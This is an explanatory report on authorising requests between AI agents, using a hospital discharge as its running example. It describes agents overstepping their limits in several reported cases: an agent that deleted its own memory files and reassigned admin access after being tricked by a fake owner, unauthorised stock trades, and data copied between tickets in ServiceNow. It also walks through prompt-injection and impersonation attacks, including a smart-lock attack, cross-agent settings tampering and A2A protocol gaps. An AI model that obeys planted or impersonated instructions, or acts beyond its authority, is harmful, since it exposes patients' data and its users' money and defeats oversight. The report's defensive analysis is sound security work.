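# Authorising and auditing requests between AI agents in clinical and other sensitive systems

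## Requests between AI agents and the permissions behind them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and the program carries it out, such as looking up a record, sending a message or changing an order. Organisations now run several agents and let them pass work to one another. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes companies in finance, health care and IT whose agents start further agents and act across company boundaries without continuous human supervision. Each hand-over is a request, and the recipient must decide whether to comply. A wrong decision can send out a payment that nobody approved or show a patient's record to someone with no right to see it.

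Computer systems have checked callers and their permissions for decades, so much of the technology already exists. Security agencies still see new risks in agents. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies published joint guidance on agents in May 2026, and CISA's notice listed privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the risks (CISA, 2026). *Privilege escalation* means that an agent does, or causes another agent to do, more than its task and its principal permit. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts.

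### Agents, tools and the path of a request

A language model by itself only produces text. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online login, classes a system as an agent if it acts on decisions that the model makes while the system is running. An agent acts through *tools*, which are functions it can call, such as a database query or a command that sends an email. Many tools are thin wrappers around existing interfaces, with a written description of what the tool does and which inputs it needs.

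The software around a model places descriptions of the available tools in the model's input. To call a tool, the model writes a structured call containing the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model takes that result into account when it picks its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that one such action may involve four separate parties: the user who wanted something, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the call. In older software, the first three were mostly the same party, or at least had a fixed relationship to each other.

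Larger jobs go to a *coordinating agent*, which much of the literature calls an orchestrator. It splits the task and hands the parts to other agents, which may split them again. In the scheme that Surapani and colleagues propose, authority passes from a human to the organisation that runs the agents, then to the coordinating agent, the agents below it, and finally the tools. They add that the coordinating agent deserves no special trust for its position near the top, and that its requests need the same checks as any other requests.

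The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the leading standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's side runs a client, and the tool's side runs a server, which might provide access to a patient database. To use a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments. In the current version, announced on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog in July 2026, each request is self-contained and includes the client's name and version. The tool's name also appears in the message header, so a gateway can allow or refuse the call without reading the rest of the message. The client supplies its own name, so its identity has to be proved another way. The protocol's rules for this, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), are optional. If an operator adopts them, the client must attach a token to every request, and the server must confirm that the issuer intended the token for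 that server alone.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) handles communication between agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Google launched it in April 2025, a first stable version followed in March 2026, and that August it moved to the foundation that also hosts MCP. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card is a file that gives an agent's name and skills, the address for requests, and the kind of credential a caller must present. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working", "completed" or "input required". Messages carry the exchange, and artifacts are the task's outputs. The protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the sender sees its card and the state of the task but not its model, memory or tools. Version 1.0 requires an authorisation check on every operation,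 as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains, but the protocol leaves most of the work of establishing identity and authority to other standards.

### Tokens, scopes and logs

*Authentication* establishes who is calling, and *authorisation* determines whether that caller may do what it asks. These are separate checks, so an agent with a valid token can still lack authority for a particular act.

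A *credential* is a secret, key or token that a party uses to prove its identity or its permission. MCP relies on *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them. A server that checks only the token cannot distinguish the rightful holder from a thief with a copy. A token's *scope* is the set of actions and data that it permits.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) takes its procedure for issuing tokens from OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person grant a program limited access without giving it a password. Usually, the client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses, directs the client to the service that issues tokens, and may specify the scope the request needs, such as permission to read files. The client sends the user to that service, the user approves, the service issues a token, and the client repeats its request. If the agent later tries to write a file,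 the server refuses again and specifies the missing scope, and the client can request a broader token. MCP has the client request its old scopes along with the new one so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. As a result, an agent's permissions tend to accumulate over a long job.

*Least privilege* is the rule that every account, token and agent should have only the permissions its task requires. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to hospitals. It argues that permission to modify records may make a model more useful to clinicians, but also makes the consequences of misuse proportionately worse. The rule is hardest to follow for *service accounts*, which belong to software instead of a person. One service account often does work for many people, so its permissions have to cover whatever any of them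 might need.

An *audit log* is the stored record of requests, decisions and actions that people review later. An *alert* is a message that a monitoring system sends to staff when something in the log looks wrong, ideally early enough for them to step in.

### Prompt injection

Most of these controls were designed for programs that do what their code specifies. A language model may not do what it is told, because its behaviour depends on the text it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that tells a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, the model may do so. This is *prompt injection*, in which an agent obeys instructions contained in text it was given as data.

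The article's title compares this attack with an older one, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers prevent the older attack by passing the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no such separation, because they receive instructions and data as a single run of text and predict what comes next. David C therefore concludes that a complete fix may never arrive, though a future model design could overturn that conclusion. Developers can already make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to rank their instructions above anything in the data, or by marking clearly which text is data. But an attacker who fails can reword the text and try again.

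Planted instructions can enter a hospital's systems in many ways. Goh and colleagues note that they could sit in imported clinical notes or outside documents, which a model connected to the health record would then process. Anyone who can get a referral letter into the file can put text in front of an agent. Goh and colleagues want software to screen inputs for known attack patterns before the model sees them, but David C is wary of blocklists because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Neither would rely on screening alone. Goh and colleagues add a check on every tool call and a clinician's approval for high-impact actions. David C emphasises safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do whatever the model has read.

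Designers therefore have to assume that any agent might be following an attacker's instructions. David C puts the worst case for a single agent at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. With several agents, the worst case can be more severe because one agent's output becomes another's input. A sentence planted in a letter can be carried into a summary and then into a request, which arrives from a recognised agent with a valid credential. Security engineers use the term *confused deputy* for a party that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions on someone else's behalf.

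### A hospital discharge

Suppose a doctor decides that a patient can go home today and tells the hospital's coordinating agent to arrange it. The coordinating agent sends three requests over A2A. It asks a records agent for a summary of the stay and the current medication list. It asks a pharmacy agent to prepare the take-home medicines. It asks an agent belonging to the patient's insurer to confirm that the policy covers two weeks of home nursing. Each of the three agents uses its own tools, perhaps over MCP, and sends back a result. The coordinating agent then uses the results to draft a discharge plan for the doctor to sign.

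The table shows one sensible way to divide permissions in this invented case. It follows a safeguard that Goh and colleagues suggest for a discharge assistant. The assistant may prepare medication changes, but it needs a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list or places a referral.

| Party | May read | May write | May approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The patient's full record | Notes, orders, prescriptions | The discharge, medication changes, referrals |
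| Coordinating agent | The doctor's request and the other agents' replies | A draft discharge plan | Nothing |
| Records agent | This patient's record | A draft summary of the stay | Nothing |
| Pharmacy agent | This patient's medicines, allergies and relevant test results | Draft changes to the take-home prescription | Release of medicines the doctor has already prescribed |
| Insurer's agent | The diagnosis and the services the hospital proposes | The insurer's own claim file | Payment within the limits of the policy |

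The coordinating agent has almost no permissions of its own, but it can prompt the other three agents to act. Someone who subverts it gains little direct access, but can send requests that the other agents are likely to accept, such as asking the records agent to include a second patient's chart in the summary.

The words "this patient's" are also harder to enforce than they look. A records agent that serves a whole hospital will need to open thousands of charts a week, and the simplest way to set it up is with a service account that has permission to open every patient's chart. Access is then limited to one patient only if something checks each request against that limit.

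### Four questions for the receiving system

Whichever system receives one of these requests, whether it is another agent or the database at the end of the line, has four questions to settle:

1. Who sent this?
2. On whose authority?
3. Do the rules allow this act, for this patient, now?
4. Can the organisation show afterwards what happened?

South compresses the first three into one, asking whether this agent may take this action for this person or organisation at this moment.

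All four questions are easy to answer for ordinary software. For example, a program might copy new laboratory results into patient records every night. It logs in under a service account that nothing else uses, so the account name identifies the sender. It acts on the hospital's authority, which managers gave when they approved the connection. Its code contains one operation, which engineers read and tested before it went live, so it is easy to limit the account's permissions to that operation. A log entry with the account name and the time is enough for an investigator, who can look up what the program does. Most of these answers follow from the program having fixed code and therefore a fixed purpose. The answers are nearly as clear when a person clicks through a form because, as South observes, a button press is an unambiguous and auditable sign of what the user meant.

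Each of these answers gets weaker once a model chooses the calls. The account name still identifies the records agent, but the same agent may be working for forty doctors, and its name no longer shows the purpose of the call. The authority now comes from a sentence like "get her home today", and the agent has to work out what the doctor meant to permit. Nobody can list the necessary permissions in advance either. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US standards agency NIST asks the industry how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. A log entry may accurately record that the records agent opened a chart at 14:05 and still leave out the doctor, the task and the request that led to it.

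Researchers disagree about how much new infrastructure this requires. Otsuka and colleagues want identity systems for agents designed from first principles, partly because the same model can respond differently to the same input, so proof of an agent's identity gives no assurance about its next action. A doctor's badge has the same limitation, and hospitals cope by restricting what the badge opens and recording when someone uses it. Surapani and colleagues argue more conservatively that the security principles are all old, and that the difficulty is applying them together to a planner that outside text can influence. South judges that existing OAuth standards work well when everything happens inside one organisation while the user waits. The request to the records agent fits that description, but the insurer's agent belongs to another organisation, and the pharmacy agent may still be working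 hours after the doctor has logged off.

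## How one agent comes to use another agent's privileges

The confused deputy problem is decades older than language models. Hardy (1988) named it in *The Confused Deputy*, after an incident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, in a file in its own system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

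Hardy considers the checks the compiler might have made and rejects each one. It could not refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere, or every file in the system directory, because some people had legitimate access to it. Blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed and required editing the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct until the engineers added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular write.

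Tymshare's first repair was a command that let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before it opened a file. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and some authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, references that identify a thing and carry the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

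### Whose permission counts

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the problem a formal condition. Let $R$ be the set of pairs in which the first party may access the second. An agent $a$, working for a user $u$, is a confused deputy if it accesses a resource $r$ for which

$$(u, r) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (a, r) \in R.$$

The user is not allowed to access the resource, but the agent is, and it does so on the user's behalf. In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it needs it for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee is using the agent's access.

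In the hospital discharge example, the records agent's service account can open every chart. The doctor may read her own patient's chart, so the agent is not a confused deputy when it summarises that patient's stay for her. But if she asks for the chart of a neighbour who is on another ward and whom she does not treat, an agent that opens it for her is a confused deputy, because she may not read that chart herself.

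The records agent can catch an improper request only by checking the doctor's rights, but the request comes from the coordinating agent and may not mention the doctor. Checking the coordinating agent's rights would block every request, including the proper one, because that agent has no right to read any chart, while checking the records agent's own rights would allow them all. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers one agent acting for one user, and they leave open how authority carries over when one agent hands a task to another.

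The permission test can miss a planted instruction. Suppose a line in a referral letter asks for a second patient's chart, and the doctor treats both patients. She is allowed to read both charts, so the condition is not met, even though the letter's author, who is allowed to read neither, has steered the records agent to one of them. The test could catch this only if $u$ stood for whoever wrote the text that caused the access. Siu and colleagues classify this case as prompt injection instead, and they describe tracing an agent's action back to the text that caused it as an open research problem.

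### Actions the task did not need

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, start from the task instead of the user's permissions. For a user's request $q$, let $T_q$ be the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. An agent commits privilege escalation if at any point it takes an action $\tau$ such that

$$\tau \notin T_q.$$

Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, along with the values they contain, so using the right tool on the wrong patient counts as an escalation.

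This definition covers the referral letter, because summarising the first patient's stay does not require a second patient's chart. It also covers many actions that nobody would mind. For example, the records agent might look up last year's kidney results to see whether this week's are unusual for the patient. The summary would have been adequate without them, so the lookup is an escalation, even though the doctor is allowed to read those results and would probably be glad of the comparison. Siu and colleagues word their test more loosely, asking whether an action serves the task, but they apply it strictly. In one of their examples, a cooking assistant checks the user's medical records for dietary restrictions before it suggests recipes. They class this as misuse because recipes do not require medical data, although the check might help a user with a nut allergy.

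A more serious problem is that somebody has to know $T_q$. Ji and colleagues call the set "oracle-defined", meaning that they assume a perfect source for it, and they acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance. An instruction like "get her home today" may not even have a single minimal set, since the medication list could come from the patient's record or the pharmacy's system. The definition is good for labelling an attack afterwards, when everyone agrees what should not have happened. A running system needs a substitute, and Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, uses fixed rules about which information flows may lead to which tools.

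Taken literally, the definition also doesn't count the write to Tymshare's billing file as an escalation, because the customer asked for debugging output in that file and writing to it was the minimal way to provide it. The same is true of the employee who asks for salaries. So neither test is enough alone. An action is an escalation if the principal had no right to it, or if the principal had the right but the task gave no reason to use it.

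### The smart lock

Ji and colleagues' main demonstration of one agent using another's privileges uses AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which each agent's messages go to all the others. A household already has a lock agent with a tool that opens the front door. The user installs a web browser app from a third-party repository, and the app brings its own search agent, which has no access to the lock. The search agent's developer has given it hidden instructions to request that the door be open before any search. The next time the user looks something up, the search agent sends this request to every agent, and the lock agent unlocks the door.

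The lock agent was a legitimate program using the one tool it was supposed to have. Nothing checked whether the householder wanted the door open, or whether a search agent had a legitimate reason to ask. Ji and colleagues also got a benign search agent to make the request by planting the instruction in content it retrieved, so an attacker does not need to get a malicious agent installed. The researchers also ran proof-of-concept attacks on standard AutoGen and AIOS-MetaGPT. Agents in AIOS-MetaGPT message each other directly, so the weakness does not depend on broadcasting.

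Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks of this kind and relied on case studies. The cases show that these frameworks let the request through, but they don't measure how often a particular model would comply.

One reason a second agent may comply is that text can gain authority when an agent passes it on. Models are trained to rank a user's instructions above text returned by a tool, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) examines what happens to that ranking when an agent delegates. The software around the model builds a fresh input for the sub-agent and puts the subtask where the user's instructions normally go. If the first agent took the subtask from a web page, the sub-agent receives the page's words as though the user had typed them. Scheduled tasks and stored goals can have the same effect without a sub-agent, because the software saves the text and later presents it to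 the model as an instruction.

### Credentials passed down unchanged

The lock agent used its own permission on another agent's behalf. A coordinating agent can also share its permissions. The easiest way to equip a sub-agent is to let it use the coordinating agent's credential, but this gives the sub-agent all of the coordinating agent's permissions, whatever the subtask.

Surapani and colleagues use the term *authority drift* for permissions that get broader, or harder to trace, on the way from the user to the tool. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The coordinating agent passes this request to a finance agent but leaves out that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent then calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service cannot detect that the task was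 supposed to be read-only.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists over-broad authority separately from the confused deputy. The two differ in practice because an attacker who takes over a sub-agent with a broad credential does not need to persuade any other agent. If the pharmacy agent received the doctor's full token just to prepare take-home medicines, whoever controlled the agent could also write notes and place referrals. The standard remedy is *attenuation*, the rule that authority may shrink at each hand-over but never grow.

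Attenuation limits what a sub-agent can do directly, but a sub-agent can also influence the agent that called it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this over A2A in proofs of concept it built itself. A financial assistant delegated research to a malicious remote agent, which slipped extra instructions into the ongoing session. eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* reports that the assistant disclosed its chat history and tool configuration in one test and made unauthorised stock trades in another.

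Kolhe (2026), in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, attributes the stock trade to missing attenuation, and writes that the research agent had inherited the assistant's trading tool. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity systems. This explanation does not fit the steps listed in the same article, in which the assistant bought the ten shares itself after reading the research agent's reply. A narrower token for the research agent would not have prevented the trade, because that agent never used a token to trade. The trade should have been stopped at the assistant's own purchase, which the user had not requested and did not see, having been shown only a summary of the news.

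### One agent serving people with different rights

Any of the hospital's doctors can use a shared records agent to reach any chart, unless something enforces that doctor's own limits. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That* describes an analyst's assistant whose privileges were in effect passed along with the request. The resulting permission existed in practice but not in any authorisation system, so an administrator reviewing the access lists would not have found it.

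Memory can make this worse. Siu and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that loads one customer's balance to answer a question and later mentions it to another customer, who need not have asked for anything improper. At the hospital, a receptionist may be entitled to see when a patient is leaving but not why she was admitted. An agent that still has the doctor's morning request in memory could easily include the diagnosis when it answers the receptionist's question about transport. Siu and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually clear an agent's memory between tasks, which hides such leaks.

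Live agents have obeyed people who were not their owners and have disclosed sensitive information. Shapira describes both behaviours in *Agents of Chaos*, among eleven case studies from a two-week laboratory exercise. Twenty AI researchers, some of them trying to cause trouble, interacted with agents that had email accounts, file access and persistent memory. The exercise was exploratory, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is.

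### Changing another agent's settings

Some agents can gain new privileges without requesting them, because another agent can edit the file that holds their permissions. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, shows this with two programming assistants. Developers often run GitHub Copilot and Claude Code on the same project, and each keeps some of its settings in ordinary files. In the demonstration, a planted instruction led Copilot to alter the list of tool servers that Claude Code connects to. When the developer next opened Claude Code, it loaded the altered settings and ran code the attacker had chosen. It could then have changed Copilot's settings.

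Willison (2025), a software developer who covered the finding that September, explains that sensible vendors had responded to earlier reports by stopping their agents from editing their own settings, but an agent could still edit the settings of another vendor's product. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft did not consider the problem severe enough to fix immediately, though it might look into better mitigations. Embrace The Red recommends isolating each agent's configuration from the others and requiring the user's approval before an agent writes to the hidden files and folders where settings are usually stored.

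The same weakness would arise in a hospital that kept the instructions for all its agents in one shared folder. A records agent with permission to save draft summaries there could rewrite the pharmacy agent's instructions, and no message between the two agents would show the change. Permission to write to a file in that folder gives control over any agent that loads the file, even though it looks minor on an access list.

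### Permissions that combine

Agents can also do more together than anyone intended, even when each one stays within its own limits. Ji and colleagues cite a precedent from Android phones, in which one app could read the user's email credentials and another could connect to the internet. Together, they could send the credentials out, which neither could do alone. Security researchers call this *collusion*, but agents can produce the same result without an attacker or a plan. In an example from O'Reilly, an agent with permission to read a company's quarterly revenue asks a charting agent for a graph. The charting agent uses an outside service to draw it, which sends the figures outside the company.

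Something similar could happen during the discharge. To support the request for home nursing, the coordinating agent forwards the pharmacy agent's whole reply to the insurer. The reply includes an HIV medicine unrelated to this stay, so the insurer learns of a condition that the hospital had no reason to disclose. The pharmacy agent was allowed to read the medicines, and the coordinating agent was allowed to receive the list and to write to the insurer, but nobody had decided that the insurer could see the list.

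Surapani and colleagues compare this with an old problem in databases, where someone pieces together a protected fact from queries that are each permitted. Database techniques, such as adding random noise to the answers, do not transfer easily to agents, because an agent combines many different sources in ordinary language. Actions can combine in the same way. In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, an agent copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later opens the repository to everyone. Either step could be reasonable, and a check that looks at each step alone would pass both.

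This route has the weakest defences. Surapani and colleagues name two main gaps in current authorisation systems, enforcement while an agent is running and limits on combined access. The second gap widens when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), warns of failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The hospital can restrict what it sends to the insurer, but it cannot control what other data the insurer's agent combines with it.

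### The ServiceNow case

Several of these weaknesses have appeared together in a commercial product. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist feature includes agents that can find and recruit one another. Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, which sells security for such software, tested what an outsider could do with this. He set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator, one that categorised tickets and one that could read and change records. He then created a user with very few rights, who could file tickets but not read other people's, and had this user file a ticket containing a planted instruction.

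When the administrator asked for that ticket to be categorised, the first agent recruited the second. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

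Now Assist's agents run by default with the rights of whoever started the interaction. This is usually good practice because it prevents a user from borrowing an agent's broader access. Here an administrator with permission to read the restricted ticket started the interaction, so a check on the administrator's rights would have allowed the copying. If $u$ is the administrator, Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy was not met. The system lacked a check on whether categorising one ticket gave the agent any reason to open another.

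Three defaults made the recruitment possible. The available language models supported discovery, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team automatically, and each agent was visible to its teammates as soon as an administrator published it. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) quotes Costello as saying that this "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to make the settings clearer. AppOmni's account mentions no change to the defaults.

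Customers therefore had to protect themselves, and AppOmni advises them to require a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends email, and to put agents with different duties in separate teams. Approval matters most because, by AppOmni's account, the attack succeeds only when the tools run without supervision. AppOmni also recommends monitoring and sells a product for it. The article describes AppOmni's own tests and does not report an attack on a customer.

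ServiceNow did patch a separate vulnerability in its agent software in late 2025. CyberScoop reports that AppOmni's research also led to the discovery of that flaw, and that ServiceNow had no evidence of anyone exploiting it before the patch.

### Ordinary over-permissioning?

These cases can largely be seen as a familiar mistake, giving software more access than it needs. Copilot did not need to edit another product's settings, and Costello's ticket-sorting agent did not need a teammate that could rewrite records. Kolhe reports that 97% of software identities have excessive privileges. That figure suits a vendor of identity systems, but it also suggests that the problem predates agents.

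Hardy saw that reducing permissions would not remove the deputy problem. If Tymshare had limited the compiler's licence to the statistics file, the billing records would have been safe. But a customer could still have named the statistics file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten it. The compiler needed permission to write to that file to do its job. The lock agent has the same problem because it needs permission to open the door.

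AI agents differ from Tymshare's compiler in how they receive requests and decide whether to honour them. The compiler took a file name in a fixed place, so an engineer could find the line of code at fault and predict what the compiler would do next time. An agent can find a request anywhere in the text it reads, and a model decides, with some randomness, whether to act on it. Tymshare's first repair, which let the compiler state which authority it was using, therefore works poorly for agents. The compiler's code fixed the choice of authority. A model can also state which authority it is using, but the text it reads can cause it to choose the wrong one.

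Models do not always obey what they read. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a chain of agents in which a model called the Validator reviewed each task before another component, the Executor, carried it out. They planted a fabricated approval in a document that the Validator's summary drew on. The Validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it also rejected 59% of the safe ones because it treated the fabricated approval as suspicious. In a separate test, they replaced the Validator with code that forged approvals. The Executor had no check of its own and carried out every unsafe task. When they added a check of each action against a written policy, the Executor carried out none of the unsafe tasks, even though the code still forged approvals.

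## How agents prove who they are, and how they are impersonated

A forged approval works only if the recipient accepts it as coming from someone entitled to approve. *Impersonation* occurs when a system accepts or records a request under an identity other than the sender's. Attackers sometimes steal a secret to do this, but often they only need to supply a name.

### Names that anyone can type

Suppose the pharmacy agent receives a message that begins "from the coordinating agent, on behalf of the patient's doctor". The sender wrote those words, so if the pharmacy agent's model treats them as fact, anyone who can get text to the pharmacy agent can impersonate the coordinating agent.

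Models reject some false claims of authority. In the laboratory exercise that Shapira describes, a researcher sent an agent text disguised as administrator overrides and configuration patches. The agent refused more than 14 variations and replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". However, the messages also asked for restricted technical content, which the agent might have refused to give anyone.

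Another attempt in the same exercise succeeded. An agent called Ash had an owner named Chris on the chat service Discord. A researcher changed their own display name to "Chris" and asked Ash for privileged actions. Ash detected that the account's permanent user ID was still the researcher's, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same display name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations, and reassigned administrative access.

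Several researchers failed to convince Ash that they were the owner before one succeeded. The method worked again after the exercise ended, when a researcher posing as Chris reported an invented emergency and Ash emailed accusations against a named person to its whole contact list.

Shapira suggests putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions. This would help only on Discord, and it would leave the model to compare that ID with the sender's. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the two before the model saw the message, so no wording in the message could affect the result.

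Coordinating agents can be just as trusting of the labels on other agents. In each task in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave a coordinating agent a choice of four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal. Each sub-agent could carry a label, such as its model's name or whether it belonged to the coordinating agent's own model family. Swapping the family labels without changing the models behind them nearly tripled how often the coordinating agent obtained the risky response. In one run, the user wanted to free disk space with a cleaning tool whose script deleted every cache directory. The coordinating agent let a sub-agent with a false family label run the tool, and had the real family member only inspect the script.

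When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the coordinating agents still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. This rate does not measure harm, and it tended to be highest in the systems whose runs ended with the least harm. Mao and colleagues tried three defences, and hiding the labels from the coordinating agent helped most consistently.

### Real credentials in the wrong hands

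A recipient that requires a credential instead of trusting a name can still accept the wrong party. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes how this happens with access tokens. An online service often consists of many small programs that pass a token along as they handle a request. If one of them writes the token to a log file or a crash dump, an attacker who finds it can use it to start a new transaction with different details, such as a larger payment.

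Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents. An API key is a string that a service accepts as proof of permission, and it typically stays valid for a long time. Like a bearer token, it works for anyone who has a copy, and it doesn't identify the caller. According to a figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys. If five hospital agents share one key, the recipient cannot tell which of them is calling, and the hospital cannot cut off one without cutting off the other four.

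An agent can also leak its own credential if a planted instruction causes the model to repeat it. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid giving the model access to credentials. The software around the model can instead attach the credential after the model has written its tool call, so the secret never enters the model's input.

If a doctor willingly gives the records agent her username and password, the records system accepts the agent as the doctor. It cannot distinguish a chart that she opened from one that the agent opened because of a line in a referral letter. South notes that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, and wants explicit delegation to replace this practice. Kasselman and colleagues describe tokens with separate fields for the agent and the user, which let the records system identify both without the agent needing the doctor's password.

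Some systems issue credentials without checking who is asking for them. MCP, for example, uses open registration, which lets any client register with a server and receive credentials. South (October 2025) criticises this because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients. A server can use such a credential to recognise a returning caller, but not to establish who the caller is.

### Gaps in the A2A protocol

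A2A leaves gaps even when every party has a proper credential and follows the rules. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in version 1.0 of the specification, which is written mostly in ordinary English. They turned it into a *finite-state machine*, a map of the states an exchange can be in and the events that move it between them. Language models extracted definitions from the text in one pass and rules in another. After merging the results and checking them against the specification, the researchers had 929 statements, 283 of which described states or transitions. Removing duplicates left 37 states and 76 transitions. A model then searched the map for places where a check was missing, such as a sensitive step that any authenticated party could take.

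Lotfi and colleagues assume that all parties, including the attacker, follow every requirement and recommendation in the specification and turn on every optional safeguard, such as signed agent cards. They count a gap as a weakness only if the attacker can still violate a security goal set out in the specification.

Five runs produced 17 distinct candidate attacks, and an automated check discarded one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of the 15 attacks reviewed by hand were real, a reported precision of 73.3%. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it for attacks. It proposed nine in two runs, and none passed the same checks.

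Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. This score combines the precision $P$ with the recall $R$, the share of real weaknesses that the method finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With $P = 11/15$, the result is 84.6% only if $R = 1$, meaning the method missed nothing. That can be true only of the candidates it generated, because nobody knows how many weaknesses the specification contains. The precision is more informative, although the reviewers were judging their own tool.

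The 11 weaknesses affect most stages of an exchange. Nobody verifies the skills on an agent card, and the rules for trusting the keys that sign the card have a gap. A client can enter another client's conversation. While a task is running, a client can keep receiving updates after it has lost access, and access can change between a check and the action that depends on it. The protocol also doesn't check the integrity of the pieces of a long output or verify the address that receives notifications. The other four weaknesses arise when an agent pauses to ask for authorisation. The scope it receives can grow, the original principal's identity disappears, agents can wait for each other in a circle, and a pause can last indefinitely.

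Each A2A agent authenticates only its immediate caller, and the message does not carry the identity of the user who started the task. Suppose the coordinating agent sends the home-nursing request to the insurer's agent, which passes it to a nursing agency's agent. The agency's agent needs a credential for another system, so it pauses the task and signals that it needs authorisation. The signal passes back up the chain without any record of where it started, so when the coordinating agent asks the doctor for the credential, she cannot tell that the nursing agency needs it. She obtains the credential, and it passes back down through the insurer's agent. An attacker who controls that agent can keep a copy and use it later.

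To fix this, Lotfi and colleagues want a signed token to carry the original principal and the delegation chain along with the task. Any request for authorisation would have to include both, so the doctor would know that the nursing agency was asking. They would also make the credential valid at only one service and tie it to a key that the nursing agency's agent holds, so the insurer's agent could copy the credential but not use it.

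A2A groups related tasks under a *context*, whose identifier lets an agent connect a new request with earlier ones. It assigns owners to tasks but not to contexts. A client that knows the identifier of another client's context can therefore start a task there, and the server may answer from the other client's history. For example, a billing agent could enter the ward's conversation with the pharmacy agent and learn about a patient's medicines. It could also add false information that affects the pharmacy agent's next reply to the ward. Better authentication would not help, because the billing agent uses its own name and a valid credential throughout. The server can prevent this by recording who created each context and rejecting everyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it.

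Agent cards create a third opening for attackers, because each publisher describes its own agent's skills and the protocol has no way to check them. An attacker could publish a card for an agent that supposedly reviews drug interactions, receive a patient's medication list, keep the data and return an invented review. Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent party sign a statement about the skill, and that clients verify it before handing over a sensitive task. The client must get that party's key from a source it already trusts, because an attacker can sign a false statement and put the matching key on the card. The statement would not guarantee how the agent behaves when it runs.

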